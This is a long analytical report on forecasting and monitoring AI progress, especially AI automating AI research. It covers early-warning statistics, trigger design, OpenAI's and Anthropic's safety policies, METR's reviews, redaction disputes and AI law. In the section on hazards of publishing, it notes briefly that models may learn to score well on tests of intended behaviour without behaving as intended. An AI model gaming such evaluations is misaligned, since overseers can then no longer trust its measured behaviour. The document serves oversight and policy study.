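Here x is the distance from the normal state, and φ is the share of it that remains at the next measurement. The autocorrelation between successive measurements is φ, and the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as recovery slows, the variance of x grows about fourfold, even though the noise is no larger.

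Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in Michigan in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added predatory fish and compared the lake with a nearby one that they left alone. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

The method works best if the system has a stable state, something pushes it slowly towards the tipping point, the random disturbances stay about the same size, and researchers have many evenly spaced measurements. AI progress meets almost none of these conditions. Capability keeps rising, so it has no normal level to return to. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and testers replace their tests. A breakthrough can also change the pace of progress suddenly.

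Removing the trend doesn't solve the problem, and it can create a false alarm. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curve that bends upwards, the errors fall on the same side of the line for long stretches, which looks like high autocorrelation. There are also too few models to detect a rise in autocorrelation reliably. For n measurements, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about √((1 − φ²)/n), where φ is the true value. If an analyst compares two periods with 20 models in each and the true value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, which is larger than the rise. Making the rise twice its standard error would take about 126 models in each period. At one release a month, each period would last more than ten years.

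The statistics may be more useful for institutions that have to cope with AI. In a standard model with random arrivals and repair times, a team that repairs software faults has an average backlog of four faults when they take up 80 percent of its capacity, and 19 when they take up 95 percent. At 100 percent the backlog grows without limit. If AI helps people find faults faster, the team could record how long its backlog takes to return to normal after each surge. Increasingly long recoveries would be a warning that the team was approaching its limit, and it would have plenty of data.

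### Canaries chosen by experts

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a method that needs far fewer measurements. The name comes from the canaries that miners once used to detect poisonous gas. Organisers pick an event they want to anticipate and ask experts which milestones might lead to it. The experts draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to the others it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it would enable progress in several directions. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with the arrival of general machine intelligence and the use of AI to manipulate voters.

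Canaries need hardly any data, unlike ecologists' statistics, which need a long series, but they require much more knowledge of causes. They suit AI as long as the experts' causal map is right. That map could be wrong. Experts thought a high score on the virology test described earlier would greatly raise the risk of an epidemic, but novices in the later laboratory trial got much less help from AI than forecasters had expected. AI could also cause the event by a route the map leaves out.

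Even a good canary usually changes the probability of a tipping point without settling whether it will happen. Suppose experts see a 20 percent chance of a self-sustaining loop within two years. If a certain milestone would appear first in 80 percent of cases where the loop develops and 30 percent of cases where it doesn't, reaching the milestone should raise the probability to 40 percent. Organisers should ask experts for both percentages, because a milestone that would be reached with or without the loop provides no warning.

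Anthropic's account of its own history suggests a rough sequence of stages for AI research. Chatbots wrote short pieces of code for people to copy, then coding agents edited whole files, and now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, agents would build and train models themselves. The last two stages are so far apart that a useful sequence would need milestones between them, such as agents repairing a failed training run without help, choosing experiments as well as a senior researcher, or contributing a main idea to a released model. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, so by their account AI had not reached the third of these milestones when the company released the model in September 2026.

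### Which signals could give warning

Advance detection is most promising for jumps in scores and thresholds of usefulness. Accuracy per step, error correction and the performance of specially trained weaker models can reveal an approaching jump, and costs and payoffs determine roughly where a capability becomes worth using. Most of these measurements are affordable and don't require access to a company's secrets.

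Tracking the slope of a capability index is too slow to be the only way to detect a feedback loop. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, and METR's report appeared 13 months later. At 29 points a year, the index would have risen by about 31 points in those 13 months, or roughly six doublings of the time horizon. Even a company that immediately sees the scores of its unreleased models needs several models to tell a new slope from a single jump.

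Direct measurements of AI's contribution could come sooner. A company could randomly assign some research teams last year's model for a month and compare their progress with that of teams using the newest model and the same amount of compute. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the speed-up was still growing. One month is too short to judge which research ideas were good, and a company racing its competitors may refuse to slow any of its teams. But even a small trial would help separate AI's effect from that of extra staff and chips, which isn't possible with the published evidence from Anthropic.

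The other measurement to prioritise is the share of research contributions that AI makes without human help, weighted by their importance. While people still choose the experiments, their time limits how fast the research loop can run. If agents began to supply ideas that researchers adopted, that limit would weaken before the effect was visible in released models. Independent reviewers would need to judge these contributions, because a company and an outsider can disagree about the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

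## Using the data to manage risk

A measurement reduces risk only if someone acts on it in time. That requires an indicator, a trigger (a measured value at which people have agreed in advance to act), an agreed response, and a named person to carry it out. People need to agree beforehand because, once a worrying result arrives, a company may have customers waiting for the model, and anyone who wants to release it can find reasons to doubt a single test.

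Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, suggesting that governments revise any plans that assume AGI is far off if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both triggers need more detail before anyone could apply them. The first needs a list of projects and a success rate, because a system can complete some projects of a given length and fail others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes about half of the tasks that take people a working week. The second needs a definition of "automated". According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish by August 2026, but people were still supervising it.

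### How early the alarm has to come

A safeguard takes time to build, and a model may pass the trigger the day after a test. The lead time therefore has three parts:

warning needed = time to build the safeguard + interval between tests + time to analyse the results

Suppose a company needs six months to build a safeguard, tests its models every three months and takes a month to analyse the results. It needs 10 months' warning. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow roughly sevenfold in that time, so the company should start building the safeguard once tests show a horizon of about one seventh of the dangerous level. If models become dangerous at a horizon of one working month (167 hours), that threshold is 24 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed.

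The result depends on each assumption:

| Assumptions | Warning needed | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger, if the dangerous level is 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 months | 15% | 24 hours |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 10 months | 37% | 62 hours |
| Tests every month | 8 months | 21% | 36 hours |
| Safeguard built beforehand, with one month to switch it on | 5 months | 38% | 64 hours |
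| Forecast may be 1.2 doublings too low | 10 months | 6% | 11 hours |

Building the safeguard beforehand helps about as much as halving the pace of progress, and a company has far more control over when it builds the safeguard. The last row uses the error from the earlier example, where a trend fitted in August 2025 underestimated progress over the next half-year. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11 hours in February 2026, so a company that allowed for that error would have started work then.

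Outside trackers need still more warning, because they usually can't test a model until months after the company has it. The company may also be late to notice a jump in capabilities. According to the business site Inc. Russia, Anthropic acknowledged in its updated filing for its stock-market listing that it used AI to develop models and did not recognise jumps in their capabilities until development had finished. Testing partly trained models would shorten that delay.

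### OpenAI's cyber ratings

Most leading developers have published policies that set their own thresholds. METR compared twelve of these policies and found that they have three elements in common, which are capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on deployment. In the first version of its policy, the 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warned of a "concentrated burst of capability gains" if AI began to improve itself, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

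The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels for each, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

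OpenAI first treated a release as High for cyber attack, as a precaution, on 5 February 2026 (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*). If OpenAI had waited until its first High release to start a ten-month effort to prepare for Critical models, it would have finished in December, three months late.

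It actually had less than seven months, because Astra existed before OpenAI settled its rating. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause shows that the rating affected what the company did, and suggests that some controls were not in place when staff began using the model. OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the Critical rating and limited access to its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

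The seven months may not be typical, since both ratings rest partly on judgement and the first was precautionary. But anyone who sets levels can check whether they are far enough apart. If the lead time for a safeguard is ten months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the time horizon at the upper level would have to be at least seven times that at the lower one. Otherwise, work on the next safeguard has to start before models reach the lower level.

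### False alarms and missed ones

A low trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms. A simple rule for choosing between the two errors compares the cost of a protective measure, C, with the loss it would prevent, L. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the loss. If the measure fully prevents the loss, acting is cheaper on average when

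p > C/L

Suppose restricting a model's cyber capabilities for three months would cost $20 million, and the attack the model might enable would cause $500 million of damage. The company should restrict the model if the chance of an attack is above 20/500, or 4 percent. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $50 million, well above the cost of the restriction. Nine out of ten such restrictions would still turn out to be unnecessary, so a long record of false alarms is weak evidence that a trigger is too low.

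Few measures prevent the whole loss. If one prevents only a share e of it, the condition becomes p > C/(eL). A restriction that prevents half of the damage is worth imposing when p is above 8 percent, and one that prevents a fifth is worth imposing when p is above 20 percent. If it prevents only 3 percent, the threshold is 133 percent, so the restriction is never worth its cost. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision makers often neglect forecasts because a forecast alone doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome, which is the effect e measures here.

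That share can also fall without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes a gap in the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it, and the company then had to revise its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A programme should therefore test its safeguards as regularly as it tests models.

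The rule gives a rough budget for the biological safeguards described earlier. In the influenza scenario, the median expert thought these safeguards would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. At an assumed $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so the reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth $8.5 billion a year. If AI added only 0.1 percentage points to the risk and safeguards removed nine tenths of that, they would be worth $0.9 billion a year. For a loss such as human extinction, where many people would put no upper limit on L, C/L approaches zero and almost any probability justifies acting under the rule. Comparing how much risk each measure removes for the same money is then more useful.

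The rule also shows when a test is worth running. Suppose one new model in ten would lead to the $500 million attack, and a test flags 90 percent of those models and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The chance of an attack is then 33 percent for a flagged model and 1.4 percent for an unflagged one. If the restriction costs $20 million, the company should restrict only flagged models. If it costs $2 million, the company should restrict every model whatever the result, so the test doesn't help with that decision.

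Finally, the answer depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, it would lose $50 million, and on purely financial grounds it would impose the restriction only if the risk were above 40 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the restriction would benefit society but lose the company money. This conflict of interest can arise even if everyone is honest, and it is a good reason for someone other than the company to judge whether a model has passed a trigger.

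### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 weakened this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safeguards and regular risk reports.

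A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will soon have the most capable models, and the overall risk may hardly fall. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar exception, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

But a trigger that depends on rivals can fail when competition is closest. If three equally advanced companies all adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The condition would work better if it committed each company to pause once the others agreed to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's listing documents that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.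 He also reports its claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to have AI take over AI development.

The revision also weakens the evidence that companies will abide by any other voluntary trigger. If a company can rewrite its policy when a trigger becomes burdensome, the policy is more a forecast of the company's behaviour than a commitment. The remaining benefit is that outsiders can see and criticise the change.

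### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

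In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR considers this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer on the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent. For a decision with a C/L of 4 percent, such a survey couldn't show whether to act. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write any percentage.

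Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it notes that employees may feel pushed towards low-risk answers when the company asks again.

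Checking only one kind of answer creates a bias even without pressure. If two employees had mistakenly given worrying answers and two others had mistakenly given reassuring ones, Anthropic's method would have corrected only the first two. The survey's wording may have added to the bias. Its introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling a risk level in or out, and the questions in its central table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

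To illustrate its objection about acceleration before full automation, METR describes a case in which AI does all the coding, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. Anthropic's report also assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous research in other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing AI with human experts in each field.

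METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That reasoning wouldn't work for an unreleased model, which has no record of public use.

Anthropic's known response to the review concerned one error. According to METR's summary, one of the five employees had never directly answered the question about the threshold, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected the company to correct the report and prepared a second version of its review that drops this criticism but keeps the objections to the answer options and to the focus on full automation. Anthropic had acknowledged when it released the model that assessments of this kind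 would become much more ambiguous.

METR had also asked for earlier indicators of progress, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending, and Anthropic let it see data of this kind for its autumn study. The review was still slow relative to AI progress. METR began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May, and in those nine weeks time horizons would grow by about half if they doubled every 3.6 months. The review also did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

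### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy also has a more specific trigger, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans by then to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal.

In August 2026 Anthropic held that it had not reached this line. AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company kept its rating for this risk at "low", though according to ai.rud.is it expressed less confidence than in its previous report because the best task-based tests had become saturated.

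80,000 Hours reports that METR got a ratio of 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private data. The interval around METR's published estimate extends well above and below the threshold of 2, so the data can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

More data would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of "two years of progress in one" unless the company also specified what it was measuring. NDTV quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, which matches the threshold almost exactly. But if only the part that METR attributes to AI counts, the ratio is about 1.8, which is below the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from a larger training run, which would leave progress only 1.4 times as fast. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has crossed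 the threshold.

A lower trigger on the same indicator would have given little extra warning. Zvi notes that Anthropic's document on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's estimate of 1.9. Part of that increase came from adding newer models to the data, so the true pace probably changed less. A trigger at 1.5 would still have come far too late for a safeguard that takes six months to build.

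Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is in charge of the policy. In his statement defending the redactions, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

Accounts differ on how the company's updated listing documents then addressed the question. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic now considers the line crossed, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and is evaluating the implications. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has not placed any existing model above the line but may reach it very soon, and that it may amend its policy to require that people stay involved in developing AI. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic judges its overall pace separately from individual models. On either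 account, Anthropic was still deciding what the trigger meant when it should already have been completing the response.

Anthropic also remains the main judge of its own evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic did invite METR to examine parts of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

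### Timeline estimates in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes forecasting part of risk management. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter define measurable risk tiers based largely on what models can do, including at least one tier that their models have not reached. They describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, and it can draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts, but companies have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

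A set of probabilities is more useful than a single date, because the median is usually the wrong deadline. Suppose that in November 2026 a company estimates a 10 percent chance of reaching the next tier by September 2027 and a 50 percent chance by March 2028. If the safeguard costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, C/L is 10 percent, so the safeguard should be ready by September 2027. With a lead time of ten months, the company has to start immediately. If it planned for the median date, it would start six months later and accept a 50 percent chance of reaching the tier before the safeguard is ready, well above the 10 percent threshold.

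The company that makes the estimate also pays for the safeguard, so it has an incentive to predict a late date. Regulators could check for this by keeping every estimate and comparing it with the date the company reached the tier. One early arrival would prove little, but if several companies repeatedly reached tiers they had given a 10 percent chance, regulators would have good reason to require earlier preparation.

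## Organising the programme: access, independence and law

Regulators can check a company's estimates only if they can see the data behind them and employ people who understand it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build this capacity themselves.

### The 2021 proposal

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but in 2021 they learned about AI mainly by calling experts together from time to time. Whittlestone and Clark considered this too slow. Researchers already published benchmark results, papers and code that a government team could collect and analyse. Governments could also test products, as the US standards agency NIST did in 2019 when it examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different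 demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after release.

A government could use the results to check whether products comply with regulation, to rank products so that companies compete to make fairer ones, and to standardise impact assessments. It could also compare its country's research strengths with those of other countries, direct funding to neglected areas and get early warning of risks. For example, if published research on AI for cyber attacks suddenly grew, the government could spend more on cyber defence.

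Whittlestone and Clark wanted to keep the core of this work in government for practical reasons. Staff who work closely with policymakers are more likely to measure what matters for a decision, and other departments can draw on their expertise. A government that owns its datasets, search tools and indexes can also reuse them for new questions. Universities and companies could do parts of the work under contract.

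The main danger they saw was a measurement body with no link to the people who make decisions. They therefore recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a policy problem. Similar work now exists for several of them, much of it outside national governments:

| Proposed pilot | Similar work now |
|---|---|
| Record harm caused by AI systems | AI Incident Database; OECD incident monitor |
| Track AI adoption in each sector | US Census Bureau survey of firms |
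| Track who controls computing power, data and talent | Epoch AI's databases, for computing power and data |
| Hold contests in areas that matter for policy | AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence research contest that ended in 2025 |
| Track how AI changes particular jobs | Academic payroll studies; companies' own usage data |

### What governments have built

The UK's institute, founded in 2023, is probably the closest match to the proposal. It has its own technical staff and publishes some of its results, but it depends on companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

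The US counterpart is smaller and less stable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report published in La Nación, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In April 2026 the centre hired a director who left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its safety research.

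This body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. A legal mandate would make the centre less dependent on each administration's goodwill.

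The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with legal powers over the largest models. In 2024 nine countries and the EU formed an international network of institutes, which has run joint tests but can't compel a company to take part. No government has yet built the continuous public record that Whittlestone and Clark proposed.

They predicted that without such a record, companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, and industry would fund measurement to suit its own interests. The first prediction describes the present well, but their proposal would have left much of this gap in knowledge open, because they expected governments to examine only what an ordinary customer could get. Some of the most important evidence today concerns models that no customer can use.

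### Who should measure, and which models

A public body can have legal powers, handle classified information and outlast any single grant, but a change in political priorities can leave it without a leader or unable to speak publicly, as has happened in the US. A non-profit can criticise both governments and companies, but it usually needs a company's permission to see anything that isn't publicly available. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and companies cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download.

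A non-profit with deep access must also protect other organisations' secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) also reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it has increased its spending on security.

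Commercial auditors may find it easier to hire quickly, but they have a financial reason to please the client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A large fee can create a similar conflict. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts also question the independence of current reviews because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers. One remedy would be for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the evaluators.

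The programme also has to decide when to test. Tests after release need no permission, other researchers can repeat them, and they can draw on evidence of how people use the model. But they come too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release avoids this, though a company's launch date may leave testers little time.

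Even a test just before release can be too late if the risk comes from a company's own use of the model. METR tried a fixed assessment window instead. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A common window lets readers compare companies over the same period, whatever their release schedules.

A programme that tests only public models can also miss a change of pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, is based partly on unreleased models. If an index rises by 29 points a year and the public sees models six months late, the public is about 14 points behind, which is nearly three doublings of the time horizon.

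### The dispute over redaction

Evaluators with access to unreleased models may face limits on what they can publish. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow studies and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have this access, along with company hardware and office space, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

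METR wrote its November report under an earlier arrangement that gave Anthropic wider rights to redact. McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity as well as the worry about helping rivals, and accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR said that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the METR report appeared, gives three arguments for publishing the evidence itself. Competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, can join the debate over standards. Readers can also judge how well the evaluators did their job, which makes it harder for a company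 to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that Congress should ask for the full report.

Anthropic's August risk report shows that a public version can omit important information other than technical details. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration. A sentence about that uncertainty would not have shown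 rivals how to speed up their own research, so the fear of helping them is a poor reason for leaving it out.

OpenAI disclosed more in November, when it published its log-perplexity (the logarithm of perplexity) on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the level at which models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. The figures reveal little about how OpenAI made this progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that they help competitors see where the company stands but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

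Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit, measured this way, and on what companies must achieve before exceeding it. Published scores can't be compared directly across companies, because each company's models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.9 per token with four characters to a token, and another scores 1.0 with five. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better per character (0.20, compared with 0.225) despite doing worse per token. An inspector could run every company's models on the same secret text and report the score per character.

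On 18 November OpenAI went further and called for a legal requirement that laboratories track and publicly report indicators of AI research automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that evidence on the subject now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. A common rule would keep any company from falling behind its domestic rivals by being open. It would also suit OpenAI, which already collects such data. But it would only partly meet Anthropic's objection, because foreign companies could read the reports without having to publish their own.

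### How often to report, and what it costs

The International AI Safety Report added updates because its first edition quickly became outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that between January and October 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5 to 25 percent, and reasoning models went from a recent development to an everyday tool.

If an annual report takes three months to write, its data are 15 months old just before the next edition appears. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 18-fold in that time. The data in a quarterly report that takes one month to write are never more than four months old, and horizons slightly more than double in that time. If a monthly report also takes one month to write, its data are at most two months old, and horizons grow by about half.

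Monthly results are too noisy to show a change in the trend, so a programme could publish test results as they arrive but reassess the trend only once a quarter.

The best available staffing figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site. It reports that METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. A team of that size could repeat the study roughly four times a year. An illustrative yearly budget for monthly testing, with staff at an assumed $300,000 each, might look like this:

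| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with access to companies | 2.5 people at each of four companies | $3.0 million |
| Staff who build and run tests | 3 people for each of eight domains | $7.2 million |
| Human baselines | Eight new task sets at $340,000 each, as in the cyber example | $2.7 million |
| Computing | Eight tests of four models every month, at $30,000 per test | $11.5 million |
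| Total | | $24.4 million |

The computing price lies within the range that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra. If each company had only four new models a year and the programme tested each once, the total would fall to about $17 million. Both totals exceed the US centre's budget, but the larger is less than a third of the UK institute's. For comparison, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Shared software can also reduce the cost. METR has released its platform for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

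### What the law requires

Current law requires developers to report some of the information a tracking programme needs. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

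| Law | What the largest developers must do | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | The AI Office, which can demand documents, test models itself or appoint experts to do so |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of the risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue |
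| New York | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is ten times higher. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

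The EU has the strongest inspection powers of the three, but its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may escape them. California's law covers internal use, but by default its largest developers send their summaries every three months to the state, not to the public. Neither law requires companies to publish a measure of AI research automation, which OpenAI's proposal would add.

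US federal policy remains voluntary. Companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the tests cover or what happens when a model does badly. By November, President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. These steps change who gives advice but not what companies must disclose.

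### Hazards of publishing

Whittlestone and Clark hoped that public rankings would make companies compete to build better systems. That works only if building a better system is the easiest way to raise a score. Cotra notes that companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. A programme can check for this by keeping a second, unpublished test of the same behaviour. If scores rise on the published test but not on the unpublished one, companies are probably training for the published test.

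A published measure is more likely to distort behaviour if it becomes a legal limit. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved greatly through later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also give companies a strong reason to put even more effort into the training it doesn't measure.

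Published results can also help criminals. If a programme announces that one model is far better than the rest at finding software flaws, attackers learn which model to use when defenders do. Security researchers often give a software owner about 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it publicly. A programme could likewise warn the operators of essential services before it publishes such a result.

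Publishing results can also encourage racing. A laboratory that sees a rival pull ahead may cut its safety work to catch up, and national rankings like those Whittlestone and Clark proposed could have the same effect on governments. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace appeared shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing, so investors could read a warning about risk as a reason to buy. A programme could reduce this pressure by publishing only industry-wide figures and giving each company's results only to regulators. But the public could not then see that Anthropic's index has accelerated more than OpenAI's, or ask what either company is doing about it.
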